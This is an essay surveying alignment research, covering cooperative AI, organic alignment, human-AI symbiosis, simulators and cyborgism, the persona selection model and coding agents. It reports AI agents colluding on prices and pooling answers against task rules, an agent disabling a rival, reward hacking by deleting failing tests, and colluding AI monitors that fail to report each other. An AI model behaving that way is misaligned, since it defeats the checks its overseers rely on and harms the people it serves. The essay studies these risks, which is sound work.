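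Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people, impossibility theorems about voting apply, and people may have a reason to mislead the robot. For example, a cooking robot might watch what three flatmates order for a week and then make whatever will please them most in total. One of them loves sushi, which the others won't eat, and hates curry. He might order pasta, his second choice, all week to keep the robot from making curry. But he would then go without sushi for that week, and Fickinger and colleagues studied how far such sacrifices discourage people from misleading the robot.

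### Cooperative AI

Most people who have to deal with one another partly disagree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field for such cases, to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field covers both machines that cooperate and tools that help people cooperate, such as translation or reputation systems.

Dafoe and colleagues organised the field around four abilities. A self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic could use all of them without giving up its own goal of getting its passenger home. It needs *understanding* to tell whether the driver alongside has noticed it and what she is trying to do. It needs *communication* to show that it wants to cross. The other driver may make room only if she believes the car will keep moving and not stay in her lane, so it needs a way to make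 a believable *commitment*. All the drivers might also do better under *institutions* such as well-designed congestion charges.

Language models have made these abilities easier to test. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had models play four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all players do so. It varied how many past rounds the models could see. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time when it saw one past round, 58.9% with ten, and 25.3% with eighty. Gemma-3-12B stayed at about 100% throughout. Llama-4-Scout-17B also stayed at about 100% in one game, but in another its cooperation rate rose from 0.7% with two past rounds to 99.3% with three, then fell to zero with five.

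In game theory, memory usually helps cooperation because players who remember can punish cheating. GPT-OSS-20B's decline suggests that this doesn't reliably hold for language models. Each figure is an average of three runs in which the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures are better evidence that cooperation is fragile than of exactly how memory affects it.

Gemma's steadiness isn't obviously a virtue either, since a player that always cooperates is easy to exploit. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models with and without arrangements meant to sustain cooperation, such as repeated play and reputation. In its test of whether current models need such arrangements, the more cooperative ones, such as GPT-4o, died out as the population adapted, and everyone's payoffs fell. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues report a more hopeful effect. They trained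 a single "seed" agent to cooperate, and its behaviour spread to untrained agents that talked and negotiated with it. Presumably a badly behaved seed could spread its habits the same way.

### Society as a patchwork

Dafoe and colleagues looked for gains that different parties could share. Joel Leibo, who contributed to that paper, has since considered what to do when communities disagree about what counts as a gain. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that much alignment work relies on the unstated assumption that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics. Their main example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. They suggest dropping the assumption and asking "How can we live together?"

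They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a very large quilt. Courts, customs and habits of compromise hold the patches together, and the patches don't have to match. Rival parties in a legislature can pass laws because they follow the same procedures, even if they never come to want the same things.

Leibo and colleagues recommend many specialised AI systems over one that behaves the same way everywhere. A comedy-writing assistant and a technical-support assistant might run on the same underlying model, but a mildly offensive joke that suits the first would be unacceptable from the second. A single system for everybody has to be bland enough for the least forgiving setting. They want systems to have more information about the situation they are in and to keep learning from approval and disapproval, and they want communities to be able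 to adjust the norms of the systems they use. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over all this.

The essay is persuasive about manners and moderation, where often no answer satisfies everyone, but it describes no working system and has less to offer on dangerous agents. Leibo and colleagues expect some machines to seek power, as some people do, and would rely on institutions to stop any one of them, or any tight coalition, from dominating. This could work among rivals of similar strength, but if one system could outgrow the rest, its own goals would matter a great deal. They consider an AI strong enough to manipulate the feedback it is meant to learn from, and they call for decentralised feedback that gets stronger under attack, but they don't explain how to build it. They also let the provider of the underlying model keep basic safety guardrails across every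 patch, so someone still has to choose rules for communities that disagree.

### Organic alignment

Softmax is a research company whose leading figures include Emmett Shear and David Bloomin. Its mission statement from April 2025, *scaling alignment*, proposes that agents who depend on one another can come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, much as liver cells and muscle cells do different work but both serve the organism. Softmax calls this organic alignment and contrasts it with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong. Softmax thinks such failure becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter, so control would work best while the AI is weak and people need control least.

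That criticism of control has some force, but the biological analogy is shaky. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and most can pass them on only through the body's reproduction, so they share an interest from the start in a way that people and AI systems don't. A body also kills its own cells when that benefits the whole, and few people would accept being treated that way. Softmax also expects organic alignment to turn each successful group into a larger agent with its own goals. Whether such an agent was safe would depend on how much weight it gave to the interests of the people in it.

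Softmax has built simulations and games in which agents might learn to cooperate. Its open-source code base, Metta AI, is for simulations in which many agents learn by trial and error. By October 2026 Softmax was also running leagues of multiplayer games that people could enter with their coding agents. The first goal in its mission statement is agents that align with each other in small groups. Alignment with humans is still only an intention, planned for the end of a long series of larger and more capable groups.

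The company's plan for training is at a similar stage. Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, proposes "reinforcement learning from social evolution", which would reward agents for finding and maintaining cooperation that survives selfish incentives. He reports no training results. He starts from an online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. People who press red always survive, while people who press blue survive only if most others do the same. Chatbots that answered quickly tended to choose blue, while those that reasoned at length tended to choose red. Agarwal worries that training on mathematics and code teaches models to find the individually safe answer and overlook what the group could achieve. But he also says that small changes in wording change the answers, and if everyone presses red, everyone lives. The poll is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes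 models less cooperative.

### Symbiosis

Several recent writers want a more equal partnership than the "symbiosis" that Licklider proposed in 1960. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (2024), Dietrich, Fields and colleagues argue that AI should complement people instead of replicating them. Their ideal machine is a motivated team player that recognises when it can't solve a problem alone and knows whom to ask for help.

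Others recommend partnership because they expect control to fail. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that forcing AI systems to comply gives them a reason to deceive, and prefers to treat alignment as a social contract. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) addresses the worry about deception with a simple condition: good behaviour spreads if people decide which systems get copied and the penalty for bad behaviour exceeds what a system gives up by behaving well. This assumes that a system can escape the penalty only by behaving well. If it can merely look aligned, or copy itself where nobody is watching, the same selection may favour systems that only appear to behave well.

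*Eigenism* (2026) proposes replacing containment with a personal bond. Over years of conversations and jointly solved problems, an AI would come to regard its relationship with a particular person as part of its identity. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) similarly treats safety as keeping very different kinds of mind in stable coordination. Both argue for a general approach, but neither shows that such a bond would hold once the AI was far more capable than the person.

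In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to argue that mutual need won't keep people and AI cooperating. His model divides a fixed stock of resources between people and an AI. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as before AI. If human work and institutions account for 30% of the AI's output, an AI that cares nothing for people still gains by leaving them 25% of the resources, and both sides benefit. If robots take over most of that work and the human contribution drops to 10%, the AI gains only from deals that leave people less than a tenth of the resources, which is less than half of what they need.

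Even while an AI still needs people, it can use strong bargaining power to push them towards what they would have if talks broke down, which may be less than they had before AI existed. Once the AI needs nothing from people and they can't seriously harm its interests, their welfare depends on how much it cares about them. In Mohseni's model, using the same example, the AI has to give human welfare at least 76% of the weight in its decisions when its capability is 10, and 99.7% when its capability is 1,000. These figures depend on the units, but the required weight keeps rising with capability as long as the AI always has a use for more resources.

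Defenders of symbiosis can point to mitochondria, which have lived inside much larger cells for well over a billion years. Mohseni replies that the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the essential work. American farms likewise kept far fewer horses and mules once they had tractors. Barnett, who had assessed Drexler's scheme, has objected that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that, although the partnership would be over, people could then keep what they had if the AI didn't outbid them for land and energy.

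Mohseni's conclusion depends on AI becoming independent of human work, which he assumes without trying to prove. New tasks for people might keep appearing. If he is right about independence, his argument refutes any proposal for symbiosis based on trade. It is a weaker objection to *Eigenism*, because a bond that really made an AI care about someone would be a form of alignment. But supporters of *Eigenism* would have to show that they can produce such care, which is the problem other alignment researchers already face.

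### Cooperation against outsiders

Machines that cooperate well with each other may disadvantage other people. Two fleets of self-driving cars with a private signalling system could coordinate their movements and leave everyone else stuck at the junction. Dafoe and colleagues named exclusion, collusion and coercion as possible downsides of their programme from the beginning, and some methods can clearly be used for both cooperation and harm. One is opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what another agent learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that the technique can induce cooperation or extort other agents.

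There is now a fair amount of evidence for the objection. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that pricing agents based on language models can settle on prices above the competitive level by themselves, and that it may be legally difficult to attribute intent to them. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which one agent could easily have taken an apple, but waited for a rival to come close and then disabled the rival. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents broke the rules of their task in 2026 by pooling answers, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported and OpenAI acknowledged.

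Aligning each system separately does not seem to be enough either. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave 12 tasks to simulated consultancies and software teams made up of aligned models. The groups produced better solutions than single models, but their behaviour was less aligned.

One reply is that people have the same problem and have learned to limit it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperation and examines which human remedies might work for AI. Competition authorities, for instance, often spare the first member of a cartel to confess. An AI agent could get a similar reward for reporting its partners, but the offer works on companies because they fear fines, and an agent may have nothing comparable to lose. According to the paper,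 researchers still lack a systematic understanding of how to adapt such measures. In *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2026), written for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia and Ammann call for new technical and institutional foundations for trust between people and machines, most of which have yet to be built.

Another reply is to choose the monitors carefully, and the people Mohseni criticises can use his model to do so. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave 20% of their resources to people and badly behaved ones keep everything. If monitors catch half of the offenders and confiscate half of what each one has, the expected loss is 25%. That is more than the 20% that well-behaved AIs give up, so bad behaviour doesn't pay. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, and the badly behaved ones don't report each other, detection falls as they spread. In this example, they take over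 once they make up more than a fifth of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. Human monitors would qualify, but they would struggle to keep up with agents that exchange thousands of messages a minute.

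## Simulators and cyborgism, from 2022

In September 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had been working at the AI-safety company Conjecture, argued in the essay *Simulators* that some of the most capable AI systems of the time had no goals of their own. These were base models, language models trained only to predict text, such as the original GPT-3. Janus proposed a new category for them because they didn't fit any of the older ones, including agents, genies, oracles and tools.

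### A physics engine for text

A base model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the text is "The detective opened the", the model might give 30% to "door", 10% to "letter", and tiny probabilities to thousands of other tokens. A short program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text to produce a page.

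Janus compared the way a base model generates text to physics. The physics engine in a video game takes the current position and speed of every object and computes the next moment, using the same rules for a falling rock and a thrown spear. In a base model, the learned rule for continuing text corresponds to the laws of physics, and the text so far corresponds to the current state of the world. Janus called the rule a simulator and what it produces simulacra. These can be characters, whole conversations, or things without minds, such as weather reports.

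Suppose the story has a thief who wants to get out of the house and a detective who wants to catch her. To predict the text well, the model has to produce sensible plans for both. The model is not a goal-directed agent, though the thief is one for as long as the scene lasts. It has no goal that depends on who wins, so if this sort of story usually ends with the thief making a careless mistake, the model will probably produce that mistake.

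The same distinction applies to knowledge. A pupil's failing a chemistry exam doesn't show that the laws of physics are bad at chemistry, since another pupil governed by the same laws may pass. Likewise, a base model may give a wrong answer only because the text so far made one likely. People kept finding that, with a better prompt, GPT-3 could do things that earlier tests had suggested it couldn't.

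Janus thought it was a mistake to describe a base model as an agent whose only goal is to predict well. Such an agent would have reasons to improve itself and resist shutdown, like Omohundro's chess robot, and it would steer towards text that is easy to predict, such as endless repetition. But training doesn't reward any of this. The model predicts the next token of text that already exists, and the training program adjusts it according to how much probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's own output never enters the text, so training can't reward the effects of its predictions.

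This is a good argument about base models, but it doesn't show that the characters they simulate are safe. Janus held that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limits of its own ability. A simulated swindler with access to a real bank account could do damage even though the model simulating it has no goals.

The comparison with physics is also loose, as janus acknowledged, because a physics engine has the complete state of its world, while a page of text leaves out most of what caused it. A base model continuing an anonymous letter has to infer who wrote it and why, so the same opening can lead to a sincere confession on one run and a comic sketch on the next.

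### Four weaknesses as strengths

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus turned this picture into a research plan, *Cyborgism*, a name coined by Conjecture's Connor Leahy. They expected humanity to eventually lose control to powerful agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. In the meantime, they wanted to use language models to make progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI had recently published a plan to train models as research assistants that would take over more and more of this work. Dupuis and janus thought such training would make dangerous agents arrive sooner and waste what base models were already good at.

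Dupuis and janus listed four reasons why base models make poor substitutes for a human researcher. They argued that each of these weaknesses is an advantage to someone who uses the model differently.

- A base model doesn't pursue goals. If she types a question, it may reply with three more questions, because questions often come in lists. But it also has no favourite conclusion to return to, so she can change a few words and send it down a completely different line of thought.
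- It loses the thread. It can take in only a limited amount of text, and it treats its own mistakes as a sign that more mistakes should follow. On the other hand, she can delete a page and get a fresh start, which she couldn't get from a colleague who had been defending a theory all morning.
- It has little contact with the present. It doesn't know today's date unless the text includes it. For the same reason, it will go along with almost any premise, and can continue the minutes of a meeting in 2041 at which the inspectors discuss how the company fooled them.
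- Its output varies wildly in quality. A company selling a chatbot to the public has to worry about the worst answers, but a researcher who can throw those away cares about the best ones.

An invented example shows how much the last point can matter. Suppose a reliable assistant's ideas always score 6 out of 10, while 90% of a base model's ideas score 2 and 10% score 9. The base model's average is only 2.7, but the chance of getting at least one 9 in twenty tries is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. The researcher is better off with the base model only if she can recognise the 9. The method therefore suits problems where judging an idea is much easier than having it. It would be little help with the protein in Yudkowsky's argument, which no biologist could check by reading its sequence.

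### Why oracles and genies didn't solve the problem

Dupuis and janus objected to the research needed to build an oracle or a genie, but left open whether either would be safer to use than an agent. A genie ordered to write to a coal company must keep to the task, remember what it has already done, find the company's current address, and avoid blunders. An agent trying to stop global warming needs the same abilities.

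An oracle needs the four weaknesses repaired nearly as much as an agent does. It has to try to answer the question when many other continuations are likely, break a hard question into parts without losing track, keep up with the facts, and be right consistently. Anyone who repairs them to build a safe oracle has therefore also done much of the work of building an agent.

The overlap is real, but AI companies had strong commercial reasons to fix the same weaknesses, so a small group of safety researchers could hardly have delayed agents much by refusing to help. The argument is stronger as a reason for those researchers to work on something the companies were neglecting.

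In *Cyborgism*, the person is supposed to be the only source of goals. Dupuis and janus describe thinking as a long series of small steps. An agent's preferences have little effect on any one step, but the effects add up because they push many steps in the same direction. If a researcher works with an AI that has its own preferences, two sets of preferences steer the work, and one is hidden inside a neural network. A base model's steps are highly structured, but it doesn't make a less accurate prediction now to steer the text toward a preferred outcome later. If only the person's preferences steer the work, it should serve the person's goals. Dupuis and janus accept that the person and the model together form an agent, but one with human goals.

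### Steering with Loom

Janus came to this way of working through play. In the summer of 2020, the only public way to use GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and janus was soon spending hours a day on it. The first continuation was usually much worse than the best of several, so janus kept pressing "retry" and waiting fifteen seconds for the next. Often more than one continuation was worth pursuing, but the game could not keep them all. Janus eventually wrote a web program that played many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once.

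In one of the stories that followed, a character interrupted a fight scene to describe a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible futures together. Janus got another character to ask about it, and a later branch of the story included an operating manual that described the interface. Janus built Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3.

Loom stores text as a tree. A person can generate several continuations from any point, read them side by side, choose one, edit it, and generate again from there. The other branches stay in the tree so she can return to them.

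An example with invented figures gives a rough idea of how much steering this involves. Suppose the researcher generates five continuations, each a paragraph long, keeps the best, and does this ten times. There are 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, possible sequences of choices. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among five supplies log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits, and ten such choices supply about 23. She reads only fifty paragraphs to do this. To select as finely among finished texts, she would have to generate nearly ten million of them and pick one.

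Reading more continuations at each step has diminishing returns. A choice among 100 supplies 6.6 bits, less than three times as much steering as a choice among five, but requires twenty times the reading. Choosing more often takes less reading for the same amount of steering, and janus rarely let the model run for more than a paragraph before choosing again. Janus generated from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations at a time, depending on the situation, and seldom typed more than half a sentence. Janus's largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch ran to about 300.

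But the researcher could convey 23 bits by typing four or five words, since English prose carries very roughly one bit per letter. By the same measure, ten paragraphs of 300 letters each contain about 3,000 bits. Her choices influence the direction of the text but account for less than 1% of those bits, and the model supplies nearly everything else. Janus had noticed something like this, and wrote that it was possible to control any feature of the text but only a limited number at once.

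Janus also admitted that GPT-3 was too weak to help much directly with alignment research. The benefits were mostly indirect and came from long practice with the model, which led to the ideas in *Simulators*. It also led, in 2020, to an explanation of why models do better when they write out their reasoning, about two years before most researchers recognised this. The case for cyborgism therefore depended heavily on what people might do with later models.

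### A trial on philosophy

In 2023 Dupuis ran a group on cyborgism at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try AI-safety research. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, posted that May, discusses how to use language models to aid thinking while handing them as little agency as possible. Its companion piece, *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* (2023), is a case study in which the pseudonymous ukc10014 describes using models to write a reply to Paul Christiano's essay on whether an AI that didn't share human values might still be a good successor to humanity.

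The study used three models. The base model was code-davinci-002, which ran in Bonsai, Conjecture's version of Loom. Developers had trained the other two, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and ChatGPT-4, with reinforcement learning from human feedback to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

ukc10014 began with a summary of Christiano's essay and used the base model to generate questions and ideas about it. When the prompt had the model write in Christiano's voice, the results sometimes read like a repetitive parody of him. A second prompt described a panel of thinkers who had gathered to consider the question from a cosmic point of view, with philosophers such as Derek Parfit alongside writers from other fields, such as Donna Haraway. This brought in more varied ideas. It also brought in sources that didn't exist, including one by a "Genersurzenko, V.", though the views attributed to them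 seemed reasonable.

Trees with many short branches worked better than trees with a few long ones. On a long branch, the original question dropped out of the model's context window, and the output drifted into ranting or repetition. Janus had written stories with branches hundreds of pages long, but a change of subject does less damage to a story than to an argument.

ukc10014 then turned to ChatGPT-4 to break the essay's questions into smaller ones, summarise two of Parfit's books, and help draft the reply. It was good at clarifying points that Christiano had left vague, and it gave a decent explanation of what he and a commenter disagreed about. The smaller questions were useful but held few surprises after the base model's. Asking for comments on the entire draft rarely produced anything interesting, while asking about one section worked better. The tuned models tended to support whatever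 a leading question suggested, and it was hard to get useful criticism from them.

None of the models helped much with planning the argument. Someone also had to read pages of output to check whether the model had made things up and whether its suggestions improved the reply. ukc10014 didn't know Parfit's books well enough to judge how good the summaries were.

ukc10014 says this was not a rigorous or quantified study. It gives no figures for time saved and doesn't compare the result with a reply written unaided. ukc10014 couldn't tell whether the models had reduced the work, increased the confusion, or both. One person's experience with one essay can't show whether cyborgism works, but it does fit the argument about variety. The base model was most useful at the start, when a bad idea took a few seconds to discard, and the models were least useful where checking their output took longest.

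### Helping the wrong researchers

Cyborgism was supposed to speed up alignment research without speeding up AI development in general. In *Cyborgism*, Dupuis and janus discuss at length the possibility that it would fail. They compare improving an AI to improving a missile. An engineer can refine the missile's shape and the launcher's aim, but the wind limits its accuracy until she installs a computer that steers it to the target. Similarly, most ways of making an AI more useful seem to involve giving it a little more control.

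A saved Loom tree records which continuations a person chose, perhaps thousands of times, and a company could use it to train a model to make those choices. Dupuis and janus warned that it would always be tempting to collect data on the human's part in the work and automate it.

They were most worried that good tools would spread to the people building more powerful AI. They argued that some tools might help alignment research much more than capabilities research, because alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, while capabilities research relies largely on trial and error. They also proposed avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use products, keeping parts of the work private if necessary, and shutting the project down if the risks became too great.

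This reply is weak, as they partly recognised. They expected such barriers to hold less well the more the methods accelerated research. The plan matters only if the methods work, and in that case they would be hardest to keep within a small community.

Some readers doubted that the tools would be useful enough to steal. One cited Amdahl's law, as Gwern had against tool AI, and expected cyborgism to speed up research by less than 50% because the person would remain the slow step. Another replied that the same law limits how much damage a badly directed cyborg could do. But Amdahl's law applies to doing the same work faster, and Dupuis and janus mainly hoped for kinds of thinking that people can't do without a model. They conceded that much of their evidence was anecdotal.

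### Doubts about who is in control

A commenter raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. The authors replied that this mattered a great deal, and that finding ways to keep the human fully in control was the whole point of the project. They had already said that the research needed a formal account of agency, since without one they might build a system whose goals didn't come from the human.

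Another commenter, who was enthusiastic about the project, thought the unqualified claim that the human does the steering was false. The model's characters sometimes pursue goals, and a good deal happens inside each paragraph before the person chooses. The person's choices supply only a small share of the information, which supports this worry. She can choose only among the continuations she sees, and if all five lean the same way, she has to notice the slant and write something herself. A base model has no motive to slant them, but the text it learned from may slant them anyway.

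Heavy use can also change the person. A reader who had built a similar tool described no longer sensing a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned others about losing sleep and being hurt by what the characters said. Janus had also felt the barrier disappear, and had designed interfaces to make this happen. Seeing several continuations at once made the hurtful ones easier to take, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. Janus thought that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs. Someone this immersed might still make every choice, but it would be hard to tell how much the model's output had shaped their preferences.

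### From base models to trained characters

In *Pantheon Interface*, which came out of the cyborgism project in July 2024, a person types out their thoughts one at a time, and AI characters read along and respond with questions and comments. This reverses the usual roles, because the characters are meant to prompt the person into thoughts they wouldn't have had alone.

By then, most people were using models that companies had trained to play one helpful character, and developers were turning these into agents. Dupuis and janus had warned that such training would narrow what a model can produce. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the effect as a severe loss of diversity and creativity, which can have odd results, such as a model refusing to write poems that don't rhyme. This undermines Loom's method, because choosing among continuations steers the text only if they differ.

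The idea of simulators survived the change better than cyborgism did. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply it to trained assistants, crediting janus and saying that the general idea is not original to them. In their account, a base model can simulate a huge range of characters. Further training acts as evidence about one of them, the assistant, and the model shifts towards the versions of that character that fit the evidence. Because the model learned its characters largely from human writing, the assistant can behave like a person in ways its developers never intended. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of Claude once promising to deliver snacks to the company's employees in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

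The theory also accounts for a strange experimental result. Researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code users requested, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the requests so users explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer had this effect.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model initially gives a 90% probability that the assistant is competent and decent, 9% that it is careless, and 1% that it is malicious. Suppose also that these three characters would insert an unrequested flaw 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time. Multiplying each character's probability by its flaw rate gives 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.005, which add up to 0.0104. After one such flaw, the probability of the malicious character therefore rises from 1% to 0.005 / 0.0104, or about 48%. If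 the user had asked for the flaw, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, so the probabilities would hardly have moved.

One reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so a model that learned to write it might only have become more careless. A defender of the theory replied that the training examples looked much worse than ordinary carelessness. About a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. The defender also cited a model that learned to use outdated names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even claiming that the United States had 38 states. The reader admitted that this result was harder to explain away, but wanted surprising predictions made in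 advance. That is reasonable, because it is easy to think up a suitable character once the result is known.

Marks and colleagues tested whether a trained model is still a neutral simulator that happens to be running one character. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of writing the assistant's reply. In the message, the user promised to set a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with the sides of the coin swapped, the model tended to favour the result that led to the task the assistant preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

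This is a problem for anyone who wants to practise cyborgism with a trained assistant. A neutral predictor would not favour the side of the coin that suits the assistant. The trained model shifted its predictions towards what its character would like, and Dupuis and janus had relied on base models not doing this. Someone who used such a model in Loom would share control over the direction of the text with it. Marks and colleagues point out that the assistant's traits may simply carry over into other text, without any separate agent behind the character. They also found that, outside conversations, trained models mostly continue text much as base models do.

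Some people who had followed these ideas for years were unimpressed. One called the post a nice summary of cyborgist views from about two years earlier and said it didn't fit models with character training very well. When others asked what to read to catch up, somebody answered that people mostly keep up with that discussion by talking in person. This makes the criticism hard to judge, though there was newer written work. *Character training and persona steering*, part of a review of AI-safety research, lists Jan Kulveit's *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* and several studies of how to measure and control an assistant's traits. Another reader defended the post, noting that the coin experiment, at least, was new.

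Another reader expected the line between the model and its character to blur as developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its outputs. Marks and colleagues agreed that this could happen, since networks have learned to play chess at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human character to draw on. Such training grew substantially during 2025, but by the end of the year they hadn't found their theory any worse at predicting assistants' behaviour. They were unsure whether that would last.

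## What happened when language models became agents, from 2023

In 2023 a programmer who wanted help from a language model usually typed a question, read the reply, and copied any useful code into another window. A timeline of Anthropic's own work in *When AI builds itself* dates chatbots to 2023–2025 and coding agents, which write and edit whole files, to 2025–2026. Montti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that Google has also moved its Gemini models from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

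Karnofsky's idea of a tool AI was a fair description of the chatbots, and Gwern was right that agents would follow. It was still unclear whether the new agents had the kind of goals that had made people fear agents.

### What scaffolds and reinforcement learning added

Developers turned base models into chat assistants by training them on conversations and on people's ratings of their replies. After this training, a model answered a question instead of continuing the text with more questions. The assistant still only produced text, and its task ended with each reply.

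A scaffold is ordinary program code that lets the same model act by calling it repeatedly and connecting it to tools. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a booking website that shows the wrong dates. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of commands it can use. The model writes a command to search the code. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. The model then writes commands to edit a file and run the tests. If two tests fail, the scaffold adds the error messages to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the model writes that it has finished. Programs such as AutoGPT were doing this by the spring of 2023. The scaffold gives the model a way to act, a record of what has happened, and a regular reminder of the goal, without changing anything inside the model.

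Reinforcement learning made models much better at using such a loop. When training chat assistants, developers mostly rewarded single replies. To train an agent, they can let the model attempt the booking fix a hundred times and reward the attempts that end with every test passing. Training then makes the steps in those attempts more likely, without anyone having to work out which steps were right. Developers use a similar method to train "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

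Janus argued that training doesn't push a base model to steer towards anything, but this argument doesn't cover a model whose developers reward it for what its commands achieve. If the reward depends on passing tests, for example, training will make the model more likely to delete a failing test when that works and nobody has guarded against it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The agents improved quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites figures from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, on the length of tasks that AI can reliably finish alone, measured by the time a person would need. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. The length used to double every seven months, which would roughly triple it in a year. More recently it has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase over a year.

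### How much the agents do

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This is close to the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction.

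Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research the agents do, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads" the work, which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

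To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. Claude might well misjudge how much credit AI deserves, which could distort the 26%. Such an error is less likely to explain the rise since February if Claude graded both months in the same way.

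Google DeepMind was more cautious in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

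The two companies' percentages measure different things. Google measured how many code changes involved a person, and about 12% did not. Anthropic measured who led each research task, and people still supervised the 26% that AI led. In both cases, agents did a great deal of work towards goals that people chose.

Choosing what to do next may not remain a human job for long, though. The Next Web also reports an internal Anthropic experiment on difficult decisions about the next step in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

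Supervision has already changed because agents take too many actions for people to approve each one. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and checking each for ten seconds would have occupied nearly 17,000 people full time. Software does most of the checking. One system examines actions before the agent carries them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 go to a person, as IT之家 reports. Karnofsky wanted a person to decide whether to act on a plan. At this scale, people can set the goal and look into a few suspicious cases, but they have to trust software with the rest.

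The essayist Venkatesh Rao thinks an agent can still be mainly an instrument for seeing. In *A Camera, Not an Engine II*, he calls an agent a camera when it does more seeing than doing, and an engine when the reverse is true. A coding agent that runs fifty small experiments to find a fault and then changes one line is a camera, while one that rewrites the whole program on its first guess is an engine. Rao thinks agents have seemed like engines because people have mostly used them in domains like chess, where an agent could foresee almost any surprise by calculating better. The distinction is useful for deciding how to work with an agent, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has goals, since a burglar who studies a house for a week is also doing more seeing than doing and still has a goal.

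### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

In November 2023 some people were asking when those who had expected goal-directed AI would admit that language models didn't seem to want much. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that language models were also bad at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering. He thinks this is more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want much.

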